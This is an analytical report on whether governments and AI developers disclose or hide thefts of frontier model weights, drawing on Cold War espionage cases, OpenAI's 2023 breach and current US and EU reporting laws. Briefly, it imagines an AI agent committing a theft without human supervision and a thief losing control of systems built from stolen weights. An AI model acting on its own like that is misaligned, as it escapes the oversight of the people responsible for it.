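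The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since Brown also thinks the prospect was small. The McMahon Act had banned most sharing more than three years before Fuchs's arrest, so the arrest can't explain why the wartime partnership ended. It may be one of several reasons Congress did not relax the law in 1950. The Americans already had what they wanted from the modus vivendi, and Donald Maclean's flight in 1951 made matters worse. The Canadian spy scandal had also helped to make the Act so strict, so the Act's effect can't be fully separated from that of espionage. Full cooperation returned only with an agreement in 1958, after the Soviet Sputnik launches had given the Americans a new reason to want help.

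In October 1950, a few months after the trial, Bruno Pontecorvo, another physicist from Harwell, disappeared to the Soviet Union, where Moscow could ask him what he knew. Turchetti, in *Atomic secrets and governmental lies*, found that British diplomats negotiating with the Americans considered playing the case down, while the press played it up. Brown, who cites Turchetti's work, goes further and says that the government designed its inquiry to avoid more damage to the nuclear talks. On either account, British officials had a motive to minimise a loss that the rival knew all about, because they were worried about how an ally would react.

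### Chinese hackers in Japan's defence networks

In autumn 2020 the NSA discovered that Chinese military hackers had got into Japan's classified defence networks. The public did not learn of it until August 2023, when The Washington Post published *China hacked Japan’s sensitive defense networks, officials say*, based on interviews with a dozen anonymous current and former American and Japanese officials. Three of the Americans said that the hackers had deep, persistent access and were after anything they could get, including military plans and assessments of Japan's weaknesses. Schneier (2023) notes in *China Hacked Japan’s Military Networks* that how the NSA found them is not public.

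Here the victim learned of its loss from its ally. General Paul Nakasone, the head of the NSA, and Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser, hurried to Tokyo. They told the defence minister and then the prime minister, according to Radio Free Asia's *Tokyo downplays US report of Chinese military hack on Japan*. (Hughes and Ogi put Nakasone's visit in 2023, but that was the year of the newspaper report.)

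The Japan Times (2023) reported that the hackers kept their access through 2021 despite the warning and American appeals to close the gaps. A former intelligence official quoted in the South China Morning Post's *US warned Japan that China was hacking its defence networks, officials say* said that Tokyo wanted proof of the intrusion and that some intelligence is too sensitive to share in detail. Japan was also understandably reluctant to let the Americans into its networks, since few defence ministries would welcome foreign inspectors, even allied ones.

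In public, both governments mentioned only friendly cooperation. When a Japanese minister visited U.S. Cyber Command in August 2021, Nakasone spoke of "further strengthening our alliance". In November Anne Neuberger, another deputy national security adviser, went to Tokyo, and officials later said her visit finally produced a way forward. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Emily Horne* (2021) described the trip as part of American efforts to counter ransomware and promote international cyber cooperation. Japan set up a larger cyber command in March 2022 and planned to expand it to 4,000 people by the end of 2027.

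Japan's government confirmed very little after the hacking was reported. Its chief spokesman, Hirokazu Matsuno, said that "we haven't confirmed the fact that security information has been leaked", and the defence minister would not discuss individual attacks. Neither of them denied that hackers had got in. According to *Pentagon confident on sharing intelligence with Japan despite China hacking report* (2023), a Reuters report carried by MalaysiaNow, the Pentagon left it to Japan to speak about its own networks and said it was confident that intelligence sharing would continue. Both governments had a reason to play the matter down, because they were due to meet South Korea ten days later at a summit on closer security ties.

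The United States keeps about 56,000 troops in Japan and would depend on Japanese cooperation in a war over Taiwan. American officials feared that the breach had endangered information they share with several allies. Unnamed officials told the Post that Japan's networks were still not secure enough, which could slow further sharing. Japan's foreign minister, Yoko Kamikawa, admitted the danger when she answered questions in parliament about another Chinese breach, of diplomatic cables. Ryall's *Japan risks losing trust of US, other allies* quotes her as calling information security "an extremely important foundation" for sharing information with the United States and others.

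There is no public sign that Washington stopped sharing intelligence with Japan. *US, Japan Deepen Cyber Security Cooperation* (2026) reports that the two governments promised after talks to expand intelligence sharing. Crónica Viva's *EEUU y Japón refuerzan la cooperación cibernética* (2026) reports that their defence ministers agreed in October 2026 to speed up the exchange of cyber intelligence. But an agency can leave a document out of a briefing without telling anyone, so outsiders wouldn't necessarily see a reduction in sharing.

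### Telling allies in confidence

A victim can also tell its allies privately and keep the theft from everybody else. This works best when only a few people need to know and the ally can act on the warning without attracting attention. The ally also has to believe the warning. The Americans struggled to convince Japan's government of unwelcome news about its own networks. A government reporting a theft from its own developer should find it easier to be believed, because few governments would invent such an embarrassment and it can show the developer's logs. In the imagined theft, it could describe the six weeks of copying without mentioning the source in the thief's laboratory.

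If the victim flatly denies the theft in public, its ally must either repeat a lie or contradict the victim, and the denial will look terrible if the truth comes out. Refusing to comment reveals less than an admission and is easier to defend later than a denial. Matsuno's careful wording gave the government some of this flexibility, although it would not have reassured readers.

A theft disclosed to allies may not stay secret for long. The Japanese breach stayed out of the newspapers for nearly three years, until officials talked. The Canadian spy ring stayed secret for only a few months, and the news came out just as Congress was deciding how much to share with the allies who had kept it. The thief may hear much sooner if it has an agent in the allied government, as Moscow did when Kim Philby received the Venona translations in Washington. An ally's precautions can also give the secret away.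 If one of its ministries suddenly stops using the developer's older models, people will ask why. Telling each additional ally makes a leak more likely, but any ally the victim leaves out will have a grievance when it learns that others knew.

The thief can exploit that grievance by making sure the uninformed ally learns of the theft, perhaps just before the talks on AI limits open. It can do this without confessing, by anonymously tipping off a journalist that a copy of the model is circulating. The tactic loses most of its effect if the victim has already told the ally.

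The thief can also try to discredit whoever gives the warning. Three days after the Post's story, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs discussed a WikiLeaks report of American spying on 35 Japanese targets (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on US Cyber Espionage Targeting Japan*, 2023). The spokesperson called talk of Chinese hackers disinformation and accused Washington of trying to infiltrate other countries' networks under the cover of helping them. The accusation was shrewd because Tokyo had been reluctant to let the Americans into its networks. It doesn't seem to have worked, judging by the later agreements.

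### No known duty to tell

Allied governments have recently gained some access to frontier models and some information about them. As far as is publicly known, they have not gained a right to be told when weights are stolen. A US export rule of January 2025 gave eighteen close allies preferential treatment and placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect.

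On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly separate users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a second letter, on 26 June, exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for the more specialised model, and that foreign access to the widely used one returned on 1 July. Britain and the United States also test models together. In July their institutes published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights.

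These arrangements deal with who may use a model and what it can do. None appears to require a government or developer to notify allies if somebody steals the weights, though confidential terms may exist. The 2007 agreement between Japan and the United States would not obviously help, because it protects classified military information that one government has given the other, and a private developer's weights normally don't fit that description.

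Officials would also have to know about a promise to give notice in order to carry it out. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed to continue full atomic collaboration after the war, but Roosevelt told nobody in his government. Brown calls the agreement a dead letter. A similar understanding between two leaders about stolen models would be useless if the intelligence service that discovered a theft did not know about it.

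### Other rivals

Keeping other rivals from learning that a country's developer can be robbed seems a weak reason for its government to stay quiet, because the weaknesses in leading developers' security are already public. An announcement would prove that somebody had succeeded, which might encourage an undecided rival, but it would hardly surprise a competent intelligence service.

The danger is greater if a second rival learns that a copy exists outside the developer's control. That rival could offer the thief money or technology for the copy, or try to steal it from the thief, whose laboratory may be easier to enter than the developer's. The thief would probably prefer to keep the model to itself, since every new holder reduces its advantage, but it might share with a close partner. The victim's silence lowers the risk that other states will seek a copy, but it has no effect on a partner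 the thief has already told. It also prevents the victim from openly asking other governments to refuse a copy.

### Neutral governments and customers

Neutral governments and foreign customers have fewer secrets to withhold, but they can take their business elsewhere. They may reasonably ask whether intruders who reached the weights also reached customers' data. A country that chose the victim's technology for its lead may also reconsider once another state has the same model, though a thief short of chips may be unable to supply that country. The theft also suggests that the model is good, since a state is unlikely to go to such trouble for a second-rate one.

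Customers had other reasons to doubt American suppliers after June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to the two Anthropic models without warning, and that the French president said European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. They compare this with Europe's decision to build its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because it could not fully rely on assurances from the United States, its longtime ally.

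A hidden theft could cause the same kind of alarm. If the victim abruptly restricts foreign access to its best models while it looks for the intruders, and won't say why, customers may take the restriction for political pressure and look for another supplier. Disclosing the theft would at least explain the restriction. A private warning is less useful here than with allies, because a developer with thousands of foreign customers can't tell them all and expect the theft to stay secret.

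## The domestic public, legislators and investors as the audience

A government that warns its allies about a stolen model may still want to keep the news from its own citizens. Officials will usually cite national security. That may be true, but they may also want to avoid blame for poor security, escape public pressure to retaliate, or protect a policy that the news would endanger. A government could admit to some of these motives but not others, so it helps to separate them.

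### Three motives for silence at home

A theft makes the developer look careless, and it makes the government look negligent if anyone had warned it. Newspapers have already reported how poorly the leading American developers did in RAND's security reviews, so a minister would have to explain why nobody had acted. No official can openly defend silence as a way to avoid embarrassment, because that would admit both the failure and the concealment. Officials with this motive need another reason, and protecting a source is convenient because outsiders can't check it.

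Avoiding pressure to retaliate is a more respectable motive for concealment. Once the public knows that a rival state has the model, legislators and journalists will ask what the government plans to do, and the government has no way of getting the weights back. A leader who would rather wait might have to announce sanctions that achieve little. The government can't give this reason at the time without revealing the theft, but it could explain afterwards that it wanted to choose a response without being rushed.

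Public pressure to retaliate may be weaker than leaders fear. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider gave Americans scenarios in which an enemy did similar damage by different means. Respondents were less willing to support retaliation by force when the enemy had used a cyberattack. Stealing weights destroys nothing, so calls for military action would probably be weaker still. The study is less helpful on sanctions or expulsions, which place little burden on the public and are easier to demand.

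A government may also conceal the theft to protect a policy. In the imagined case, the legislature might refuse to approve a trade deal or any agreement from the coming AI talks because the other side has just robbed one of the country's leading companies. Or the government may have promised to regulate AI developers lightly on the theory that they can look after their own security, and the theft would cast doubt on that theory.

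Whether such silence is defensible depends on how long it lasts and who has to make decisions in the meantime. Negotiators often keep things confidential until a deal is done, and many voters accept this. But the theft is evidence of how far the other side can be trusted, so a government that hides it until the legislature has approved the deal has obtained that approval by withholding a relevant fact. Silence meant to keep regulation light would be even harder to defend, because the theft is evidence on the question legislators are debating.

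Whether the government briefs legislators in a closed session gives outsiders some evidence of why it is concealing the theft. A government that fears only a public outcry loses little by telling a few senior members of an intelligence committee, who then share the responsibility. If it fears blame or wants to save its policy, it has strong reason not to tell them, since they can hold hearings and vote against the policy. The evidence isn't conclusive, because legislators sometimes leak, and an agency with one source in a foreign laboratory may not want to tell anybody.

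### OpenAI's silence in 2023

The government and the legislature can make these choices only if the developer tells someone about a theft. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems, and the company told neither the public nor the FBI. The breach became public in July 2024, when the New York Times reported it, citing two anonymous people familiar with the incident. The Star reprinted the report as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models.

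OpenAI's executives told staff about the hack at a company-wide meeting in April 2023, but decided against a public announcement because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They also saw no threat to national security, since they thought the hacker was acting alone and knew of no link to another state. Fortune (2024) also reported that the company did not alert law enforcement.

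The executives may have been right about the hacker, but they decided who was responsible without help from the agency best placed to check, then used their conclusion as a reason not to consult it. A private individual can also sell what he has stolen to a government. None of the reported reasons concerned keeping information from the hacker, so the executives seem to have stayed silent either to keep the theft from outsiders or because they saw no duty to disclose it.

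The breach also divided the company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. He said the company cited a leak of other information but that its real reason was political. A spokesperson said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. He alluded to the breach on a podcast shortly before the newspaper reported it.

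The secret lasted about 15 months, even though the whole staff could have known it. That is longer than one might expect and could give a developer some encouragement. But a stolen model would be much bigger news, and more employees would presumably think the public ought to know. In the imagined theft, everyone whose work stopped for four days would want an explanation.

### Stolen weights in American emergency planning

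*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US government could detect and handle an AI emergency. In one of its three scenarios, an American developer has built a model that can do AI research. The developer plans to pause further work until it has better safeguards. Intelligence agencies pick up signs that foreign states know about the model. A foreign actor then steals the weights, probably with help from an insider, and tries to use them to build more powerful systems. The thief might lose control of those systems or use them to attack other countries.

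Wasil and colleagues wrote that the government would have few options after a theft, so they put most of the effort into prevention, such as locking down the data centre or disrupting the attacker's operations in advance. They did not discuss whether to tell the public. Their one suggestion for afterwards was that the government might need to coordinate with every actor that held the weights, but coordinating with the thief would reveal that the government knew about the theft.

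They also worried that the government might not hear about such dangers in time. Their scenarios included alarmed employees who did not know whom to contact. They recommended regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline answered by people with relevant training, and government auditors inside the companies.

In 2024 the government had one formal channel, an executive order by President Biden that required developers of the most powerful models to report who possessed the weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. State legislatures have since passed laws on reporting incidents, and California's also protects certain employees who report dangers. A worried employee is therefore better off than in the 2024 scenario, at least in California, but the new laws do little about a theft of weights.

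### What the law requires in December 2026

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to "frontier models", defined as general models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not they have been released. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Copying a model's weights without authorisation counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

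A theft that has hurt nobody is therefore not reportable under that clause. If the thief used its copy a year later to shut down a hospital and a patient died, the theft would become reportable, assuming the developer learned of the connection. Developers must also disclose an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Read literally, this rule doesn't cover a harmless theft either, because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and the theft does not become one until somebody is hurt.

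Another part of the definition covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can mean more than a billion dollars of damage to property, including intangible property. Stolen weights might well be worth that much. But the damage has to come from a frontier model doing something dangerous, such as carrying out a cyberattack or a theft without meaningful human supervision. A theft by human burglars would therefore not qualify, though one that an AI agent committed on its own initiative might. A fall in the developer's share price would not count towards the billion, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

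New York's legislature first chose a broader definition. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a law firm's summary of the 2025 bill, theft of weights was a reportable incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul then reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed on a version that used much of California's wording.

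That wording included the injury condition, which is now in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The reporting duty, set out in the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), begins on 1 January 2027.

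Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests, but officials may pass them on. California's office can send a report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government after weighing the risks to trade secrets and national security. The public gets only anonymised annual totals, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Legislators could therefore learn of a theft that voters never hear about, even if it injured somebody.

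The European Union's rules are broader. Its AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how they can comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that developers who sign it promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the EU's AI Office within five days. The code counts the copying of weights as such a breach. The deadline for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure is two days. The AI Office must treat what it receives as confidential.

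Only the American securities rule would bring the theft to the public. Since 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, has required listed companies to disclose a cyber incident under Item 1.05 of a public form within four business days of finding it "material", meaning important to a reasonable investor. Foreign companies listed in the United States make similar disclosures on a different form, as SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) notes.

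According to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*, the company may delay the announcement if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and tells the SEC so in writing. The Attorney General can grant 30 days, then another 30, and in extraordinary national-security cases a further 60. After that, the company needs an SEC order to delay further. In 2024, the Justice Department twice let the telephone company AT&T delay revealing that hackers had taken customers' call records.

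The two Republican commissioners objected when the SEC adopted the rule, and LexBlog describes continuing efforts to rescind it under a Republican majority. In April 2026, SIFMA, which represents securities firms, joined other financial trade groups in asking the SEC to drop or narrow Item 1.05. According to LexBlog's summary of their letter, they complained that companies have to disclose an attack while it is still going on, which alerts the attackers, and that the Attorney General's exception is too narrow and too complicated. The SEC does not appear to have repealed the rule as of early December 2026.

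| Rule | Must the developer report a theft that has hurt nobody? | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rule, listed companies only | Yes, if the theft is material | Four business days after the company finds it material, unless the Attorney General allows a delay | SEC and investors | The incident and its likely effects |
| California's SB 53 | No | 15 days for incidents that count, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | Anonymised yearly totals |
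| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | 72 hours for incidents that count, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | Anonymised yearly totals |
| EU code of practice, signatories only | Yes, if it is a serious breach | Five days | EU AI Office | Nothing, unless officials decide otherwise |

If the developer in the imagined theft is based in California, neither state law requires it to report the theft, because nobody has been hurt. If it has signed the EU code, it might have to tell the AI Office within five days, though the AI Act mainly concerns models on the European market and the developer has never released this one. If the duty applies, foreign regulators could hear of the theft before the developer's own legislature does.

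How much a company can keep from its investors depends on whether it is listed. A private company can tell its main investors in confidence or tell them nothing for a while, though it can't lawfully mislead them when it sells them shares. A listed company has to decide whether the theft is material. It could argue that it still has its own copy and has lost no sales. That argument is weak if the model was supposed to put the company ahead of its competitors, although a thief short of chips might never compete with it for customers.

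If the company decides the theft is material to investors, it will have to ask the government for a delay in disclosing it, and officials may be glad to help. A month after the discovery, when the source in the thief's laboratory starts reporting, they would have a good reason to ask the company to wait. But the delays add up to about four months, so neither the company nor the government could count on decades of secrecy like Venona's.

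The cover story is legally riskier than silence. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Blaming the four days offline on a cooling fault might break this rule if the developer said it in answer to a question about security. Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for protecting unreleased weights. A theft would lead people to ask whether the developer had followed its plan, though it would not prove that the developer had ignored it.

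### The W-88 warhead

The United States has already had one long political dispute over whether a government hid a theft to protect its policy towards the thief. It concerned the W-88, a compact nuclear warhead that the country carries on its submarine missiles.

In 1995 somebody approached the CIA outside China and handed over a secret Chinese document. It contained design information about the W-88 and technical details of other American warheads. Analysts at the Los Alamos laboratory already suspected from China's nuclear tests that it had learned to build smaller warheads. Officials from the Energy Department, which runs the laboratories, briefed Samuel Berger, then the deputy national security adviser, in April 1996 and gave him a fuller account in July 1997, when he was President Clinton's national security adviser. Clinton ordered stronger counter-intelligence at the laboratories in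 February 1998.

The public learned of the theft on 6 March 1999, when James Risen and Jeff Gerth reported in The New York Times that China had stolen American nuclear secrets and that the White House had responded slowly. Clinton was then pursuing closer relations with Beijing. He had exchanged state visits with President Jiang Zemin, and the two governments were negotiating China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Critics accused the White House of playing down the theft to protect this policy. Notra Trulock, the Energy Department's intelligence chief, said that in 1998 the acting energy secretary, Elizabeth Moler, had told him not to brief the House intelligence committee because members would use the information to attack the president's China policy. Moler denied this.

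The White House rejected the charge. Its officials said that they had acted once the evidence was firm enough, that agencies had briefed the congressional committees, and that the loss dated from the 1980s, under an earlier president. The date is a fair answer to blame for the theft, but it does not explain how the White House handled the news. The dispute between Trulock and Moler is more telling, because it concerned a closed briefing. Nobody has settled which of them was right. If Trulock was, the officials were hiding the matter from legislators who could be trusted to keep secrets but not to support the policy.

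The administration probably wasn't trying to keep the secret from Beijing. A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox, a Republican, reported in May 1999 that the CIA had concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the person with the document. Why it would do so is still unclear. But if the CIA was right, China had deliberately shown the Americans that it had the information, so it knew that they knew. The administration still had one good reason for secrecy, because the FBI was investigating a possible spy who might have destroyed evidence or fled if he had read about the case.

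The investigation concentrated on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos, whom the laboratory dismissed two days after the newspaper report. Prosecutors later charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear data, but not with espionage. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count in September 2000. The judge apologised to him for how the government had treated him.

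By then it was doubtful that the information had come from Los Alamos. Documents with similar details had gone to hundreds of addresses in the armed forces, other laboratories and private companies, and in 1999 the FBI widened its search. It was also unclear how much China had gained. In April 1999 the American intelligence agencies concluded that China had obtained classified information by spying and that this had probably sped up its work on nuclear weapons, but they did not know whether it had any full designs or blueprints. China could also have learned a good deal from published material and its own research.

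A government facing a theft of model weights could draw opposite lessons from this. The disclosure came before anyone knew how the information had leaked, and the public anger fell on a man whom prosecutors never charged with spying. The same could easily happen at an AI company with many foreign-born researchers. But the trade policy the White House was supposedly protecting survived the uproar. Clinton turned down a trade deal in April 1999, when Congress was hostile, but the two countries agreed on one that November, and Congress granted China permanent normal trade relations in 2000. If officials did play down the theft for the sake of trade, they may have taken a large political risk to avoid a delay of a few months.

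### The price of hiding

*Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, 2018) found that American listed companies lost more share value when outsiders uncovered a cyber-attack they had withheld than when they disclosed one themselves. In the month when investors found out, share values fell by about 3.6% after a withheld attack and about 0.7% after a disclosed one. For a company worth $100 billion, those falls equal about $3.6 billion and $700 million.

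Much of the difference may reflect worse attacks rather than a punishment for hiding them. Amir, Levi and Livne think that managers tend to disclose the milder attacks and withhold the severe ones. They estimate that managers disclose an attack only when investors already put the chance of one at about 40%. The sample can't include attacks that never came to light, and hiding those presumably didn't lower the companies' share prices.

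A rough calculation shows why managers take the risk. If disclosure costs 0.7% and exposure costs 3.6%, hiding is cheaper on average as long as the chance of exposure is below about 19% (0.7 divided by 3.6). If a severe attack would cost 2% even when disclosed promptly, the limit rises to about 56%. Managers therefore have more reason to hide a serious theft, unless serious thefts are also much more likely to come out. Model theft may well be, because so many engineers, officials and spies would know about it. The penalties in New York's law hardly change the calculation, since a few million dollars is almost nothing to a company of this size.

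These attacks were mostly ordinary ones on company networks and customer data, and they happened before the SEC's current rule took effect. Nobody knows how investors would react to the theft of a model's weights.

Governments have no share price, and there is less evidence on how voters react to their secrecy. Rachel Myrick's *Why So Secretive?* (2020) found in survey experiments that Americans' approval of a foreign-policy operation depended more on whether it succeeded than on whether the government had kept it secret. That is bad for a government that has lost a model, because a theft is a failure however the government handles it. But the experiments concerned operations that a government had chosen to carry out, so they don't measure how much more voters would resent a loss that officials had hidden for a year.

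## Secrets that thief and victim both keep

A government that hides a theft from its voters also needs the thief to keep quiet, and the thief usually will. Poznansky and Perkoski (2016), in *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace*, argue that hackers have least reason to claim an operation when it works without the target's cooperation, as spying and the theft of designs do. Claiming it would risk their access and gain them nothing. Both sides may therefore hide the same theft for separate reasons, without much thought for each other. In some Cold War cases, though, the two sides were hiding something worse than theft, and each kept quiet partly because the other did.

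### Why rivals keep each other's secrets

In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson asks why a state that catches a rival intervening secretly in a foreign war would help to hide it. He calls this tacit collusion, meaning that rivals keep the same secret from outsiders without an explicit agreement. According to Winter-Levy's summary in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (2019), Carson's answer is that both governments fear that a small war could become a large one.

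Shared secrecy begins when a state sends pilots, soldiers or weapons into a local war and hides the fact, because doing so openly would cross a limit that both rivals have respected. The rival finds out, as major powers nearly always do. It could publish the evidence, which would embarrass the intervening state and might win the rival some support abroad. But hawkish politicians and voters at home would then demand that it hit back, and the intervening state's leaders would face similar pressure not to retreat. So the rival fights the intruders where it meets them and says nothing in public. Each side sees the other keeping quiet and infers that it also wants to keep the war small, which gives both some reason to keep the secret.

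Carson borrowed his main image from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a theatre. On the front stage people play the parts an audience expects, and backstage they do things that would spoil the performance. For Carson, the performance is a limited war and the audience is mainly the public at home. The adversary, whom he called "a co-star" in an interview, E-International Relations' *Austin Carson* (2019), can see what happens backstage.

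The public often learns about covert interventions too, and governments go on denying them even after newspapers have described them in detail. This makes sense only if officially admitting a fact has effects that widespread knowledge of it does not. One effect is legal. Winter-Levy cites the scholar Alexandra Perina, who argues that acts a state refuses to admit can't serve as evidence of the state practice that forms customary international law. Another is political, because a rival can ignore a rumour more easily than a boast. Carson adds that a state that keeps denying the obvious still shows that it wants limits. In Goddard's (2020) *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, the political scientist Dan Reiter calls this a good argument but thinks a full answer would also have to explain why people in general get along more easily when they ignore something obvious.

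### Soviet pilots in Korea

Carson's best case comes from the Korean War, which began in June 1950 when Communist North Korea invaded the South. A US-led United Nations force came to the South's defence, and by October it was advancing towards the Chinese border. Stalin had promised Mao that the Soviet Union would handle the air war if China entered the conflict. He went back on this, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley* (1991), because he feared American strategic bombers and did not want to give a pretext for a nuclear attack. But China had almost no air force and needed cover for the bridges its army would cross. In November, Soviet pilots in new MiG-15 jets began fighting the Americans over the border.

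To hide their part in the Korean War, the Soviets put Chinese or North Korean markings on their planes and dressed their pilots in foreign uniforms. The pilots had orders to speak Korean on the radio, but hardly any of them knew it, so they carried lists of Korean phrases spelled out in Russian letters. They soon stopped using Korean in combat. The Soviets kept to another rule for longer, which required pilots to stay over Communist-held land so that UN forces could not capture one. In May 1951 Lieutenant Yevgeny Stelmakh ejected over UN-held territory and shot himself.

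Estimates of the Soviet personnel who served in the Korean air war, including anti-aircraft crews, range from 40,000 to 70,000. Soviet records credit them with shooting down 1,097 enemy aircraft, far more than the 139 losses in air combat that the US Air Force admits. They did force American B-29 bombers to stop daylight raids in the area.

American intelligence soon noticed the Soviet pilots and came to understand the limits Moscow was observing. At the end of March 1951 the Air Force Security Service, which listened to enemy radio, reported a "positive indication" that Soviet pilots were flying against UN planes. It had heard pilots and ground controllers speaking excellent Russian, with an urgency unlike that of training. In July 1952 it reported from that spring's radio traffic that Soviet pilots had flown at least 75 per cent of the MiG-15s in combat over North Korea and Chinese pilots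 about 10 per cent. It could not identify the rest. Later that month the intelligence agencies told the president, in *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea* (1952), that there were signs of a "de facto air war" between the UN and the Soviet Union. They were almost certain Moscow believed it could send more planes to North Korea without serious risk of a wider war, as long as it kept to its present methods. They doubted it thought the same about sending Soviet crews over UN-held territory, which would carry a grave risk of world war.

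Washington told the public none of this. *Evolution of Cold War Rules of Engagement* (Lineer, 1993), an American officer's master's thesis, describes three options that President Truman would have had. These are Lineer's own reconstruction and do not come from a document of the time. Truman could have announced the Soviet role, but without a captured pilot he might have lacked proof, and proof would probably have led the public to push him towards declaring war. He could have done nothing and hoped that the story would not break. Or he could have actively concealed it, which is what Lineer thinks he did. Paul Nitze, who ran policy planning at the State Department, later gave a similar reason for secrecy, saying that the American public would have demanded retaliation and that the government did not want a war with the Soviets. The historian Kathryn Weathersby, in American RadioWorks' *Avoiding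 World War III*, says that Truman deliberately went along with the fiction of Chinese pilots to prevent an outcry.

The Americans probably also had the more ordinary motive of protecting a source. Their best evidence came from intercepted radio messages, and an announcement would have revealed to Moscow how well they could listen in. As with Venona, it is difficult to separate this motive from the wish to avoid a row.

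The secret was also less closely kept than the theory might suggest. In September 1953, two months after the armistice, the commander of the US Fifth Air Force told reporters that whole formations of Soviet-flown MiGs had fought in the war, according to the newspaper report *Soviet Pilots in Korea*. Nobody demanded war with Russia as a result, though by then the fighting had stopped. The official line hardly changed. When the UN debated the treatment of prisoners that December, the American delegate accused Soviet officers of running the camps in which thousands had died but did not mention the pilots. Truman wrote in a 1954 memo that "we whipped the Russian air force."

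### The spy planes

Moscow had a different reason to keep quiet when the United States sent spy planes over the Soviet Union. At first it could not shoot them down, whereas the side that detected the secret in Korea could shoot back.

President Eisenhower was frustrated by how little he knew about Soviet nuclear forces and ordered many more risky spying missions, according to the National Archives' *Prologue Magazine Article Reveals Eisenhower's Fears about the Soviets* (2010). From July 1956 these included flights by the CIA's U-2, which cruised at about 70,000 feet, above the reach of Soviet fighters and missiles. Soviet radar detected it from the start. Moscow protested about some of the flights, but louder protests would have made it more obvious that American planes could cross the country and that its air force could not stop them. Shulsky (2019), in *Secret Wars*, a review of Carson's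 book, thinks Carson pays too little attention to this kind of motive. A government that complains about an intrusion but does little about it may only be drawing attention to its weakness.

Moscow's interest in silence ended on 1 May 1960, when a Soviet missile brought down a U-2, because publicity now showed that Soviet defences worked. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his forces had shot down a plane but did not mention the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, who had survived. American officials said that a weather research aircraft had strayed off course. Khrushchev then revealed that he had Powers and parts of the plane. Eisenhower had to admit the spying, and a summit in Paris collapsed within days. That July the Soviets shot down another American reconnaissance plane, an RB-47, near the Kola Peninsula. Time's *Nikita & the RB-47* reports that Khrushchev called a press conference,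 while Washington insisted that the plane had never come within about 30 miles of Soviet land.

The Americans had their own reasons for playing down such incidents. After the earlier loss of an RB-50 over the Sea of Japan, Eisenhower told his advisers that both sides knew an American plane heading for Vladivostok was not on a training mission. He seems to have wanted to avoid both pressure to retaliate and public discussion of the plane's mission.

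The victim of a model theft may likewise keep quiet while the intruders can still get in, then announce the theft once it has shut them out or caught somebody. An observer could therefore infer little from its early silence about what it will do later.

### Objections to Carson

Carson tested his theory on sixteen interventions in four wars and found that it correctly explained both what happened and why in twelve of them. That is a good result for a theory about secrets, but he chose wars in which secrecy was likely, and the surviving evidence may be biased. Reiter points out that authoritarian governments are better at hiding or destroying their records.

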